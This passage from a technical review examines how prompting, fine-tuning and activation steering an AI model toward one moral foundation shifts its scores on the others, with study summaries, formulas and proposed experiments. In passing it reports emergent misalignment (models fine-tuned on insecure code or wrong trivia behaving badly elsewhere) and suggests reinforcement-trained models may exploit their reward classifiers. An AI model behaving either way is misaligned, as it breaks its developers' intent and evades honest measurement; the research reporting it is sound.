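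But Yuan and colleagues did not repeat the moral questionnaire after the prompt, so they report none of the five resulting scores. Two prompts can lead to the same political position for different reasons. A model might move toward authoritarianism under the loyalty prompt because it now favours patriotism, and under the purity prompt because it now favours religious rules, without either prompt affecting the other foundation. Some questionnaire items are also political opinions. Agreeing that it's wrong for rich children to inherit a lot is an economically left-wing answer, which may help explain why fairness had the largest economic effect.

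The figures also combine the effects of telling models to endorse a foundation and telling them to reject it. Most of the models already gave left-wing, libertarian answers without any moral prompt, so telling them to endorse care could not move them much further in that direction. Much of the effect in the care row may therefore come from telling models to reject care, which is a poor guide to what happens when a developer asks for more care.

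The differences between the columns are more useful for explaining spillover. All five foundations had larger social effects when the model predicted someone else's answers than when it gave its own, and the effects were larger still when its task was to win a vote. The models seem to strongly associate valuing authority with particular politics, but to apply that association less fully to their own answers. GPT-4o also rated the reasons that models gave for their own answers as less closely tied to the target value, for every foundation except fairness. That would make sense if the prompt only partly overrides a model's default views.

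A prompt that simply described the model as a person who strongly endorsed the moral foundation of loyalty produced a social shift of 8.6 points, compared with 5.4 for the list of answers. Yuan and colleagues treat this as a check that both prompts express the same value. But the phrase "moral foundation" could also lead a model to draw on training text about the theory, including the claim that conservatives care more about loyalty. A model that was repeating such text would show the human clusters very clearly.

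### A familiar person or linked ideas

Two main explanations are possible when a prompt for loyalty also raises authority. The model may infer what kind of person would express such loyalty and answer as that person would. Or it may link standing by a group with obeying its leaders, regardless of who is speaking.

A simple formula makes the difference precise. Let k stand for a kind of person, such as a soldier or a trade unionist. The probability that the model will agree with an authority item is then:

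P(agree | loyalty) = Σ_k P(agree | k, loyalty) · P(k | loyalty)

If the model is playing a familiar person, loyalty affects only the last term. It makes some kinds of people more likely, and each kind keeps its usual views on authority. If the model links the ideas of loyalty and authority, loyalty also changes the middle term, so making even a trade unionist more loyal makes them more respectful of authority.

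This suggests an experiment in which the researcher describes the speaker in detail, then adds either a sentence about loyalty or a neutral sentence of the same length, such as one about preferring tea to coffee. Both versions share the description, so the loyalty sentence reveals much less about what kind of person is speaking than it would alone. The researcher repeats this for several very different speakers and also with no description. Below are the loyalty-to-authority spillover ratios that each explanation predicts, using an invented ratio of 0.6 for the prompt with no description.

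| Speaker | If the model plays a familiar person | If the model links the ideas |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Atheist union organiser who votes for the left | Near 0 | About 0.6 |
| Churchgoing shopkeeper who votes conservative | Near 0 | About 0.6 |

Both explanations may well be partly right, and their roles may differ between pairs of foundations. Prompting for loyalty could affect authority because the two ideas are related, but affect purity only through the kind of person the model is imitating. That would fit the finding that many models represent loyalty close to authority and further from purity.

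The experiment would need several controls for its results to be meaningful. The loyalty sentence should say "your group" without naming a country or a union, and it should avoid the theory's vocabulary and the questionnaire's wording. It has to raise loyalty by a similar amount for every speaker, which rules out characters who already score near the top. If a speaker's description directly answers an item, as the atheist's does for the item about God's approval, the researcher should drop that item for all speakers. The researcher should also test many versions of the loyalty sentence and include all of them in the average.

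None of the studies above held the speaker fixed in this way. Doing so would help the developer of the veterans' assistant, who wants loyalty without deference to commanding officers. If the spillover comes from an imagined soldier, the developer could reduce it by describing a different character, perhaps an experienced advocate who often challenges official decisions. But if the model links loyalty with obedience whoever is speaking, a new character would do little, and the prompt would have to address authority directly.

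## Fine-tuning a model on one foundation

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a developer who trains the veterans' assistant on posts about loyalty can't undo the effect by deleting a sentence from a prompt. No published experiment seems to report a full row of the spillover matrix for this method. The closest evidence comes from the training texts, from models scored only on their target foundation, and from models given a moral questionnaire after training on something else.

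### How training on one foundation reaches the others

In supervised fine-tuning, the model assigns a probability to each next token of a training text. The loss L is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually follow, so it falls as the text becomes more probable. The training program repeatedly changes the weights θ by a small step that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L_i(θ)

Here i is the foundation the texts express and η sets the size of the step. If S_j is the questionnaire score for foundation j, one small step changes it by about:

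S_j(θ_new) − S_j(θ) ≈ −η ∇S_j · ∇L_i

Training a model on loyalty posts shifts its authority score when the weight changes that make those posts more probable also affect its answers about authority. This may happen because the posts also praise obedience, or because the model uses the same weights for both ideas.

Many developers fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged. A rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind, changes a layer's output from Wh to Wh + b(a·h), where a and b are vectors learned in training. Much like a steering vector, it adds the same vector b every time, with a strength that depends on the input. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that a single rank-1 adapter can produce emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a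 model behave badly in unrelated conversations, and researchers still disagree about why this happens.

### What the labelled posts contain

The obvious training texts are the labelled Reddit posts and tweets mentioned earlier. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) describes 16,123 comments from 12 forums. Annotators could give each comment several labels.

The foundations already overlapped when the researchers chose the comments. They scored comments by their similarity to word lists for each moral concern and deliberately selected many high-scoring ones. Roughly a fifth of the about 20,000 selections were duplicates, because a single comment regularly expresses several foundations, or both praise and blame.

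The number of foundations a post is labelled with depends on how researchers combine the annotators' labels. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) gives the example of a tweet that two annotators labelled as harm and a third as care and fairness. Harm is the negative side of care, so by majority vote the tweet is only about care. If one annotator's choice is enough, it is also about fairness. The #MeToo figure given earlier, more than two foundations per tweet, is based on the one-annotator rule. By majority vote, the Reddit comments have only 6,308 foundation labels in total, and 10,220 comments count as non-moral.

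These totals don't show how many comments carry two or more labels, or which pairs are most common. *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues, 2025) charts the label combinations in both collections and reports more mixed labels on Twitter than on Reddit. A developer could keep only posts with one label, but purity has just 323 Reddit comments before any are removed.

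A comment with only one label also has a topic. The table shows how many comments in each category came from the four forums about everyday life, which cover relationship advice, confessions, nostalgia and personal disputes. The other forums are mostly about politics and world news.

| Foundation | Comments | Share from everyday-life forums |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 2,032 | 52% |
| Equality | 1,325 | 27% |
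| Proportionality | 983 | 31% |
| Loyalty | 598 | 31% |
| Authority | 1,047 | 13% |
| Purity | 323 | 47% |

A model trained on the authority comments would mostly learn to discuss politics, while the purity comments contain far more about relationships and private regrets. This difference in topic could make authority and purity look less related than they are.

Tone is another problem, because posts in the Twitter collection are labeled harm more often than care, and cheating more often than fairness. Training on them could make a model condemn things more often in general, which might raise all five scores.

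The same label can also mean different things on different platforms. Trager and colleagues trained classifiers to detect each foundation and scored them by F1, where 1 is perfect. For authority in tweets, a classifier trained on other tweets scored 0.65, while one trained on Reddit comments scored 0.38. Spillover results for authority might therefore depend on which platform's posts the developer used.

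### Models trained for a single foundation

Dognin, Rios and colleagues came closest to the experiment in *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024). They used reinforcement learning to train five copies of the chatbot OpenAssistant 12B, one per foundation. The model wrote an answer, a classifier for the target foundation scored it from 0 to 1, and the training program adjusted the weights to raise the expected score. They then tested each model on 5,000 new questions.

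| Target | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 74.7% | 96.7% |
| Fairness | 85.2% | 92.4% |
| Loyalty | 74.4% | 98.2% |
| Authority | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Purity | 78.4% | 93.1% |

These are only the diagonal entries of a spillover matrix. Running all five classifiers on each model's answers would have filled in the other entries without more training.

The scores are also weak evidence that the models came to value their targets more. The same classifiers supplied the reward and the final score, so the models may have learned to exploit the classifiers' mistakes. The classifiers also put neutral answers in the same class as good ones. The loyalty model could therefore have gained most of its 24 points by replacing disloyal answers with bland ones, which would also score well on the other four classifiers.

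*Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (2026) also uses five fine-tuned moral agents, but its algorithm pools their answers and scores the combined result. The score can't show how training for one foundation affected the others.

### What narrow training does to a whole moral profile

Full before-and-after profiles exist for models trained on material that does not target any foundation. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions, both of which are known to cause emergent misalignment. They gave the models each of the 36 MFQ-2 statements ten times.

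On this scale, −0.5 is the side of each foundation that the original models leaned toward when describing themselves, such as care over harm, and +0.5 is the opposite side. The sign is hardest to interpret for authority, because the original models barely leaned either way on it.

| Foundation | GPT-4.1, original | After wrong trivia | After insecure code | GPT-4.1 mini, original | Mini after wrong trivia |
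|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.50 | 0.25 | −0.47 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| Equality | 0.23 | −0.33 | −0.44 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Proportionality | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.42 | −0.43 | 0.10 |
| Loyalty | −0.11 | 0.13 | −0.46 | −0.28 | 0.05 |
| Authority | −0.31 | 0.24 | −0.41 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
| Purity | 0.23 | −0.23 | −0.29 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

None of these changes follows the human clusters. After fine-tuning on wrong trivia answers, all six of GPT-4.1's scores changed sign, and purity moved with equality rather than with loyalty and authority. The model may have learned to give wrong answers, and treated the opposite of its former opinion as the wrong answer to a moral question. If it had simply become callous, it would be unlikely to agree more with statements about equality.

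In GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuning on the wrong trivia left every score near the middle of the scale. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the full-size model's scores were all on the side of the scale it had originally favoured for care. This could reflect a general tendency to agree with statements. However, Vaugrante and colleagues also report that the models trained on code often gave random or irrelevant output, such as coding instructions. The 36 statements include no attention items that would help to distinguish general agreement from random answers.

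Harmless training can also change the profile. When the researchers retrained the misaligned mini model on correct answers to the same trivia questions, its six scores didn't return to their original pattern and all ended up between −0.40 and −0.49. Without a neutral training set for comparison, a researcher could easily mistake such a change for spillover from a foundation.

A study that trained a model on partisan text and then gave it a moral questionnaire would be more informative, but none seems to exist. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a well-matched experiment with ethical theories in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They started with a version of Mistral-7B that had learned to be helpful but had no safety training. Another model rewrote answers to the same harmful requests under each of four sets of principles. Three sets came from consequentialism,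 duty-based ethics and virtue ethics, and the fourth consisted of instructions to serve humans and defer to them. Each training set had 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers.

In some versions, the safety examples covered only harassment or only illegal acts, such as a request for the best time of day to shoplift, but the models still apparently took on the broader ethical outlook behind their training answers. For instance, the model trained narrowly on consequentialist answers agreed significantly more with consequentialist beliefs than with duty-based ones. However, the rewritten answers may have contained some of each theory's vocabulary, which could partly explain the result.

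Del Pinal and colleagues think this supports the idea that models learn many characters in their original training and that fine-tuning selects among them. This is the "familiar person" explanation from the section on prompting, applied to fine-tuning on loyalty posts instead of a loyalty prompt.

### Predicting the shift before training

A developer would ideally know the likely spillover before paying for any training. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed doing this for character traits with persona vectors, which are steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy. The method compares each reply in the training data with the reply the untrained model would have given to the same prompt:

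P_j = average of [h(training reply) − h(model's own reply)] · v_j

A large positive P_j predicts that training will strengthen trait j. With a vector for each of the five foundations, the same formula would predict the spillover row for any training set.

Applying this method to moral posts would take some work. It needs prompts, and many tweets don't answer anything, so the developer would have to write a plausible question for each. The vectors would also have to detect the foundations more reliably than those in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* did on Reddit posts. Finally, to convert P_j into questionnaire points, researchers would have to train a range of models and compare the predicted changes with the measured ones.

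Vectors built before fine-tuning should remain usable for a while. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that trait directions extracted early in pretraining still steered the same traits after post-training.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use another method in *From Data to Behavior*, which needs no vector for each trait. They average the model's activations over the training texts, add a multiple α of that average while a model not yet trained on those texts answers test questions, and see how its answers change. They tested this on texts designed to change how often a model named pandas, Ronald Reagan, the UK or New York City as favourites. The texts seemed unrelated to these subjects, and a keyword filter and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each one.

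| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the direction correctly in three of four cases, but badly underestimated the change for Reagan. The researchers tried several values of α and reported the best result, but a developer can't tell which value will work best before training.

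The New York failure is partly due to the choice of baseline. Training on ordinary control texts cut the model's preference for New York to 0.8 percent, and training on the biased texts left it 2.6 points higher than that. A researcher who compared the trained model only with the original would have concluded that the biased texts reduced the model's preference for New York.

To adapt this method to foundations, a researcher could replace the questions about favourites with questionnaire items and make a loyalty steering vector from the training data by subtracting the average activation for neutral posts from the average for loyalty posts. The choice of α would matter less than it did for Wang and colleagues, because α cancels out of the ratio M_ij / M_ii for small pushes. The prediction would also take less computing time than training. For Qwen3-14B, Wang and colleagues' prediction took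 about 450 seconds, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 for training.

### An experiment that would measure the full matrix

To measure spillover from fine-tuning properly, researchers need training sets that differ only in the foundation they express. Following Del Pinal and colleagues, they could start with several hundred questions and write six replies to each, all recommending the same action in a similar tone and length. Suppose someone asks whether to spend a morning tidying a neglected war cemetery. The replies could all say yes, for these reasons:

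| Training set | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Care | It would comfort the grieving families. |
| Fairness | The dead gave a lot and are owed something in return. |
| Loyalty | They were our own people. |
| Authority | The town's elders have asked for help. |
| Purity | The ground is sacred. |
| Neutral | It is nearby and the weather is good. |

Annotators who don't know the intended foundation would label every reply, and the researchers would discard a question if any annotator saw a second foundation in any of its replies. The neutral set is essential because training on harmless data can also change a model's answers. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, training on secure code raised Qwen3-14B's rate of unsafe answers from 40.8 to 47.9 percent, slightly more than training on insecure code did.

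The researchers would train a separate adapter on each set, starting from the same model each time. They would repeat this with five random seeds, which determine the order of the examples and the adapter's initial values, for 30 adapters in total. Since some foundations are easier to raise than others, they should save each adapter at several points in training and compare the versions whose target scores have risen by the same amount. A foundation that starts near the top of the scale, as care often does, would also need a set of replies that argue against it.

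Each model would take the MFQ-30 with the scale in both orders, including the attention items, and then rate the Moral Foundations Vignettes. Spillover is the difference between its scores on the untrained foundations and those of the models trained on the neutral set. To measure how much spillover comes from training texts that mix foundations, the researchers could also train models on real loyalty posts from Reddit. If authority rises much more for each point that loyalty rises with the real posts than with the written replies, most of the spillover in the models trained on the real posts comes from the posts themselves.

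Five seeds may or may not be enough. Suppose training raises loyalty by 4 points on the MFQ-30. The Norwegian correlations then predict that authority will rise about 1.3 points more than care. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation σ, and independently for each foundation, the standard error of that difference with n seeds is:

2σ / √n

If σ is half a point, five seeds per training set give a standard error of 0.45, and the predicted difference is nearly three times that. If σ is one point, the same precision requires 20 seeds per training set, or 120 adapters in all.

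## Activation steering toward one foundation

Activation steering is the way to fill in a spillover matrix that takes the least compute. The fine-tuning experiment just described needs at least 30 trained adapters, whereas a steering vector takes only a few runs of the model to compute. A researcher can also strengthen, weaken or reverse the vector, which allows checks that are hard to make with a prompt or a training set.

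Three experiments from 2026 steered language models along moral foundations. Two mainly measured whether each vector moved its target foundation. Only Andersen and Dichas published all five questionnaire scores after steering toward a single foundation, and they did so for one loyalty vector in one model. Authority rose more than loyalty in that run, but most of the change was a flattening of the scores.

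### Straight-line responses in 14 models

Yu and colleagues ran the largest experiment, on the 14 models whose representations they had compared. Each steering vector points from breaches of convention toward scenes about one foundation. They added each vector at a single layer, at the last token of the prompt, and calculated the expected rating for each MFQ-2 item from the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5.

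Activations are much longer in some models than in others, so the same push can be slight in one model and drastic in another. To make strengths comparable, they ran 10,000 web documents through each model, measured the average length r of the residual stream at each layer, and defined relative strength as:

ρ = α / r

At ρ = 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation. The researchers tested seven values of ρ from −0.2 to 0.2 at every layer and fitted a straight line to the target foundation's scores. Among the layers where the line explained at least 90 percent of the variation, they kept the one with the steepest upward slope. At least one layer qualified in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation.

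A researcher can therefore nearly always find a layer where the vector raises its target score, but the vector's moral content may not be the reason. As the first-order expansion given earlier implies, a small enough step along almost any vector changes a score roughly linearly. A random vector would raise the score at about half of the layers, so a search through dozens of layers would often find one where it did. A vector that only made the model prefer higher digits would also raise the score. Random vectors of the same length would be a useful control.

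The two failures suggest that the test is lenient. Both came from Qwen3-30B-Instruct, for care and authority. When the researchers took this model's answers from the option probabilities, it scored only 26 percent on MMLU, a standard knowledge exam with four options per question. Guessing would give 25 percent, and the base version scored 76 percent. This scoring method probably doesn't work for the tuned version, yet three of its five foundations still passed.

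The size of the effect varied a lot between foundations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one unit of α raised the care score by 0.239 points, fairness by 0.191, purity by 0.187, loyalty by 0.081 and authority by 0.041. Yu and colleagues call the weak response of loyalty and authority "alignment inertia". They suggest that training a model to be helpful and follow instructions makes something like loyalty and authority part of its normal behaviour. Subtracting the activations for everyday conventions would then remove much of the part of the vector that represents loyalty or authority.

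That is plausible, but the vignettes may just describe authority in ways the questionnaire doesn't cover. In the base models, the authority vector was the best of the five at separating moral Reddit posts from non-moral ones, so a foundation that is easy to detect isn't necessarily easy to steer.

A given amount of spillover is larger relative to the intended effect when steering is weak. If the authority vector raised care by 0.041 points, as much as it raises authority, the spillover ratio would be 1. If the care vector raised authority by 0.041 points, the ratio would be only 0.17, because the care vector has a stronger effect on its own target.

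The paper reports each vector's effect on its own foundation but not on the other four. Yu and colleagues have released their code and data, and the MFQ-2 covers every foundation, so scoring the remaining items under each vector would supply the 20 missing effects for each model. They checked general ability in 11 of the models, and MMLU scores fell by at most 2.25 percentage points within the range of strengths used. However, a vector that raised scores on all five foundations could still pass that check. They also steered with a vector from authority toward care, to compare the results with Schwartz values, but that vector is designed to separate the two foundations, so it can't show whether they normally move together.

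### Stronger vectors from sparse features

Yu and colleagues also built vectors from the features found by sparse autoencoders. For each foundation, they took the ten features whose directions were closest to the original vector and summed those directions with equal weight. Across four models, the new vector had a stronger effect than the original in 17 of 20 cases. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the slope rose from 0.041 to 0.234 for authority, from 0.081 to 0.301 for loyalty and from 0.239 to 0.523 for care.

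They conclude that alignment training had suppressed the signals for loyalty and authority without erasing them. But a stronger effect is not necessarily more specific. In this model, one feature they labelled as authority responds to job titles such as "assistant professor", and another responds to organisational management. A feature they labelled as fairness responds to the quality of evidence in medical studies.

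They could not confidently label any feature as loyalty, which they attribute to the limited number of texts they searched. The vector that almost quadrupled the effect on loyalty may therefore have worked partly through features for other concepts. Its effect on authority would be especially useful to know.

The stronger vectors also lowered MMLU scores more. At ρ = 0.2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 3.45 points with the sparse features and 0.30 with the original vector.

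### Side effects inside Llama-3.1

Hu and colleagues used a probe, rather than a questionnaire, to look at the other foundations. They added their virtue-minus-vice vectors to Llama-3.1 at twice the original length. They chose layer 17 because a probe there was most accurate at sorting sentences into ten classes, the virtue and vice of each foundation. Its accuracy was 65.6 percent, compared with 10 percent by chance.

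As mentioned earlier, the fairness and loyalty vectors also raised virtuous authority, but the probe forces some side effects, because its ten probabilities must add up to 1. It computes them from a score z for each class:

p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

Under the care vector, virtuous care gained 0.113 and harm lost 0.118, so the other eight classes gained a combined 0.005. If virtuous authority had gained 0.02, the remaining seven would have lost a combined 0.015. Under the purity vector, the two purity classes gained a combined 0.125, so the other eight lost the same amount. The purity vector would therefore seem to suppress the other foundations even if their own scores had not changed.

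The probe often confused authority with loyalty, which could explain some of the apparent spillover from loyalty to authority. For sentences about virtuous authority, it gave the correct class an average probability of only 0.49, compared with 0.71 for virtuous purity.

Hu and colleagues could avoid the forced changes by comparing classes in pairs, since ln(p_i / p_j) = z_i − z_j doesn't depend on the other eight classes. They could also use separate yes-or-no probes, which they had already trained to compare English with Chinese. With either remedy, if the probe sits at the layer where the vector enters, each z still changes by exactly λ w_c · V, where λ is the strength, V the steering vector and w_c the probe's weights for that class. The result then reflects the angle between w_c and V and doesn't measure what the later layers do.

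Their second test did measure the model's output. Llama completed neutral openings such as "When the elderly woman dropped her groceries," and GPT-5 classified each completion as virtuous, wicked or neutral. The table shows the percentage of completions classified as virtuous at different steering strengths.

| Vector | −2 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20 | 65 | 88 | 92 |
| Fairness | 14 | 36 | 66 | 76 |
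| Loyalty | 17 | 58 | 69 | 61 |
| Authority | 17 | 55 | 81 | 87 |
| Purity | 17 | 65 | 81 | 90 |

The vectors clearly affect what the model writes in both directions. Loyalty was the only foundation for which stronger steering did worse than weaker steering, mainly because more completions became neutral.

The test can't show whether the effect is specific to one foundation, because each vector was tested only on openings written for its own foundation. In one loyalty example, a team has just lost. Without steering, the model has the coach call the players losers. With steering, the coach says that they must work together. The second coach is more loyal to the team, but also kinder. In a fairness example, reversing the vector produced a narrator angry that a partner hadn't done his share of the work. The paper presents this as resentment, but complaining about a freeloader also shows concern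 for fairness.

A better version of the experiment would apply every vector to all five sets of openings. If the loyalty vector made completions about elderly women and class rules as virtuous as those about teams and nations, it would be a vector for good behaviour in general rather than for loyalty.

There is some evidence that the vectors for different moral foundations share an element. Hu and colleagues inserted each vector into the model's activations and asked the model to name the moral principle it represented. The model answered justice for both the fairness and authority vectors. For the purity vector it answered doing good and avoiding harm, which sounds more like care. The evidence is weak, because the examples come from different layers and the question asked for a moral keyword. Still, one would expect the vectors to share an element, because all five point from bad conduct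 to good.

### All five scores in Gemma 4

Andersen and Dichas made their loyalty vector from two Norwegian sentences. In one, the speaker is deeply loyal to family, group and country and will never let them down, and in the other, the speaker betrays all three without hesitation. They applied the simple recipe from the first section at layer 15, averaging over the tokens of each sentence, and then added the resulting vector to every token at a strength (α) of 5.

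Two more vectors represent the individualizing and binding clusters, each built from a contrasting pair. The individualizing pair contrasts caring about vulnerable people and fair treatment with caring about neither. The binding pair contrasts being loyal, respecting authority and looking after traditions with doing none of these. The table gives Gemma 4's scores on the MFQ-30's scale of 6 to 36.

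| Vector | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Loyalty reversed (betrayal) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Individualizing | 28.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Binding | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 |

The loyalty vector raised loyalty by 5.7 points, purity by 5.9 and authority by 8.3 (8.4 in the paper's text, presumably from unrounded scores). Care fell by 7.7 and fairness by 7.8. The ratio of each change to the change in loyalty is about 1.5 for authority, 1.0 for purity and −1.4 for both care and fairness, which gives a cluster index of 2.6.

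On its own, this row looks like an exaggerated version of the political profile. Its index is almost seven times the 0.38 that the Norwegian survey predicts for loyalty. It is also close to the 2.5 in the invented example of flattening at the start, where a clumsy prompt moved all five scores to the same value.

### Reversing the loyalty vector

Each score moved in the same direction whether the researchers steered toward loyalty or reversed the vector to steer toward betrayal. The reversed vector raised loyalty by 1.0, authority by 3.3 and purity by 1.6, and lowered care by 4.8 and fairness by 5.0. If reversing the vector had reversed its effects, loyalty, authority and purity would have fallen, and care and fairness would have risen as far as the scale allowed.

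A change that depends on the direction of the push can be separated from one that doesn't. Let Δ(+v) be the change in a score under the loyalty vector and Δ(−v) the change under its reverse. Then:

part that flips = [Δ(+v) − Δ(−v)] / 2

part that stays = [Δ(+v) + Δ(−v)] / 2

The two parts add up to the change under the loyalty vector. Andersen and Dichas point out the asymmetry for loyalty but don't split the changes this way. The last two columns below are a new calculation from their rounded scores.

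| Foundation | Change toward loyalty | Change toward betrayal | Part that flips | Part that stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −7.7 | −4.8 | −1.45 | −6.25 |
| Fairness | −7.8 | −5.0 | −1.40 | −6.40 |
| Loyalty | +5.7 | +1.0 | +2.35 | +3.35 |
| Authority | +8.3 | +3.3 | +2.50 | +5.80 |
| Purity | +5.9 | +1.6 | +2.15 | +3.75 |

The part that stays is larger for every foundation, and its effect is almost entirely to even out the five scores. Adding it to the scores without a vector gives 28.5 for care, 28.3 for fairness, 27.6 for loyalty, 27.9 for authority and 28.5 for purity. The gap between the highest and lowest score shrinks from 12.6 points to 0.9, and all five end up close to 28.1, the model's average score before steering. Under the push, Gemma 4 answers as if it largely ignored which foundation an item was about but kept its usual level of agreement.

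Care and fairness scores had little room to rise, which can explain some of the asymmetry but not why they fell by about 5 points. The other three scores started near the middle of the scale, yet they rose under steering in both directions.

The part of the effect that changes sign when the vector is reversed is a better estimate of what the vector's direction did. For each point it adds to loyalty, it raises authority by 1.06 points and purity by 0.91, and lowers care and fairness by about 0.6 each. The cluster index is 1.6, still about four times the Norwegian figure, and the signs still match a political profile.

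Weaker steering would make the estimate more reliable. In a Taylor expansion, the first term that changes sign when the steering vector is reversed grows in proportion to the steering strength, while the first term that keeps its sign grows with the square of the strength. If those terms dominate, steering at one fifth of the strength would leave a sign-changing part of 0.47 for loyalty and a sign-keeping part of 0.13. Changes this small are measurable because the scores involve no random sampling.

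Andersen and Dichas chose a strength of 5, the lowest they tried, after testing four values on NorMistral-7B, one of the models that had failed the attention check. This may have been far too strong. If the averages for two sentences differ by a tenth of the stream's usual length, multiplying the difference by 5 adds a vector half as long as the stream. Yu and colleagues added vectors no more than a fifth as long as the stream.

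### Steering toward the wrong cluster gives the same result

The results for the cluster vectors cast doubt even on the part that flips. The individualizing vector should favour care and fairness, but it lowered care by 6.1 points and fairness by 1.8. It also raised loyalty by 6.5 points, authority by 8.4 and purity by 6.9, each a larger increase than the loyalty vector produced.

The binding vector should have raised loyalty, authority and purity, but it lowered them by 2.1, 0.6 and 1.5. Care fell by 17.6 and fairness by 11.8. Four of the five scores ended between 21.5 and 23.2, near the 21 that an even spread over the digits gives.

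The loyalty vector raises the scores for loyalty, authority and purity, but so does a vector made from a sentence about protecting vulnerable people. The increase therefore can't be evidence about loyalty in particular. A researcher who had run only the loyalty vector might have attributed the higher authority and purity scores to loyalty.

The vectors may still contain a little of their intended meaning. Comparing them with each other instead of with the unsteered model is one way to look for it, because this removes any flattening they share. The table shows the average of the three binding scores minus the average of the two individualizing scores.

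| Vector | Binding minus individualizing |
|---|---|
| None | −11.0 |
| Loyalty | +3.4 |
| Binding | +2.3 |
| Individualizing | +0.2 |
| Betrayal | −4.2 |

The order makes sense because the two vectors that favour the group rank above the two that don't. But a random order would put the first two on top one time in six.

Prompts did far better than the steering vectors on the same model. The contrast between the binding and individualizing personas was 32.6 points, compared with 2.1 for the two cluster vectors under the same formula.

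Flattening also made the measure of similarity to people misleading. Gemma 4's squared distance from the Norwegian averages fell by about two thirds, from 5.42 without a vector to 1.87 with the betrayal vector. This vector pushed the model toward betraying its family, group and country, but it brought the model's ratings closer to the Norwegian averages only because Norwegians rate the five foundations more evenly than Gemma 4 does.

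### How much one run can show

Rerunning the Gemma 4 experiment with the same settings would give essentially the same numbers. The uncertainty comes from choices the researchers made once, including the sentences, the layer and the steering strength, any of which could have changed the result.

The sentences are a particular concern because both cluster pairs contrast a statement with its denial. The denial contains "ikke" (Norwegian for "not") once in the individualizing pair and three times in the binding pair, so the vectors differ in how much negation they subtract as well as in moral content. Andersen and Dichas acknowledge that they had not checked the pairs for differences in sentiment.

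They ran the vectors only with the scale in its normal order, so part of the result could come from a change in which digits the model prefers. A good steering study would test each vector and its reverse on both the normal and the reversed scale, which takes four runs per vector.

Their other models responded even worse. The loyalty vector brought the five scores of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B within 0.13 points of each other, and the betrayal vector brought them within 0.04. The individualizing and binding vectors lowered Qwen3-14B's scores to about 8.8 and 7.0, close to the minimum of 6. In NorMistral-7B, stronger steering toward the binding cluster reduced the number of different answers from four to two, then to one.

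The experiment shows that this recipe failed to isolate loyalty in three models that had understood the questionnaire without steering. Andersen and Dichas also conclude that the binding cluster is not internally separable at this layer of Gemma 4. Their data can't support that conclusion, because a vector that disrupts the model's answers to every item will fail to separate loyalty from authority whether or not the model distinguishes them.

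### Do fairness, loyalty and authority move together?

Most models represent fairness, loyalty and authority close together, with care and purity further away. The steering results support linking loyalty with authority more strongly than they support grouping fairness with them.

Hu and colleagues found that both the fairness vector and the loyalty vector strengthened virtuous authority. In Gemma 4, authority moved with loyalty in the part that flips, while fairness and care moved the opposite way. Under both cluster vectors, however, fairness stayed within 2.4 points of loyalty, authority and purity, while care fell well below all four. Those vectors worked badly, so this is at most a hint that care is separate from the other foundations.

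The slopes from Yu and colleagues also differ among the three foundations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, when each foundation was steered with its own vector, the slope for fairness was more than twice that for loyalty and more than four times that for authority. Yet this is one of the models where posts about the three foundations are hardest to tell apart. Foundations with similar representations can evidently respond differently to steering, although each slope comes from a different vector and perhaps a different layer.

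The experiments also steer toward different things. Yu and colleagues steer toward a moral topic, Hu and colleagues toward good conduct, and Andersen and Dichas toward a speaker who professes loyalty. A model could link fairness with authority as two kinds of good conduct without linking them as topics or as personal commitments. Testing all three kinds of vector on one model with the same questionnaire would show whether the disagreement comes from the vectors or from the models.

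### Building a vector for one foundation

A better vector would start with many more examples. Reblitz-Richardson provides a rough way to estimate how many. Suppose the difference between the two texts in each pair is the true direction for a foundation plus independent noise, and let q be the squared length of the noise divided by that of the true direction. The average of n pairs then has this cosine with the true direction:

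cos θ = 1 / √(1 + q/n)

In OLMo-2 1B, directions from 32 resampled pairs had a cosine of about 0.82 with the original directions. Allowing for noise in both, q is about 30. The direction from a single pair would then have a cosine of 0.18 with the true direction, rising to 0.72 with 32 pairs and 0.93 with 200. These figures are rough because they rest on probes in one small model, and a strongly worded pair may contain less noise. Still, they suggest that a vector from one pair mostly represents something other than the intended foundation.

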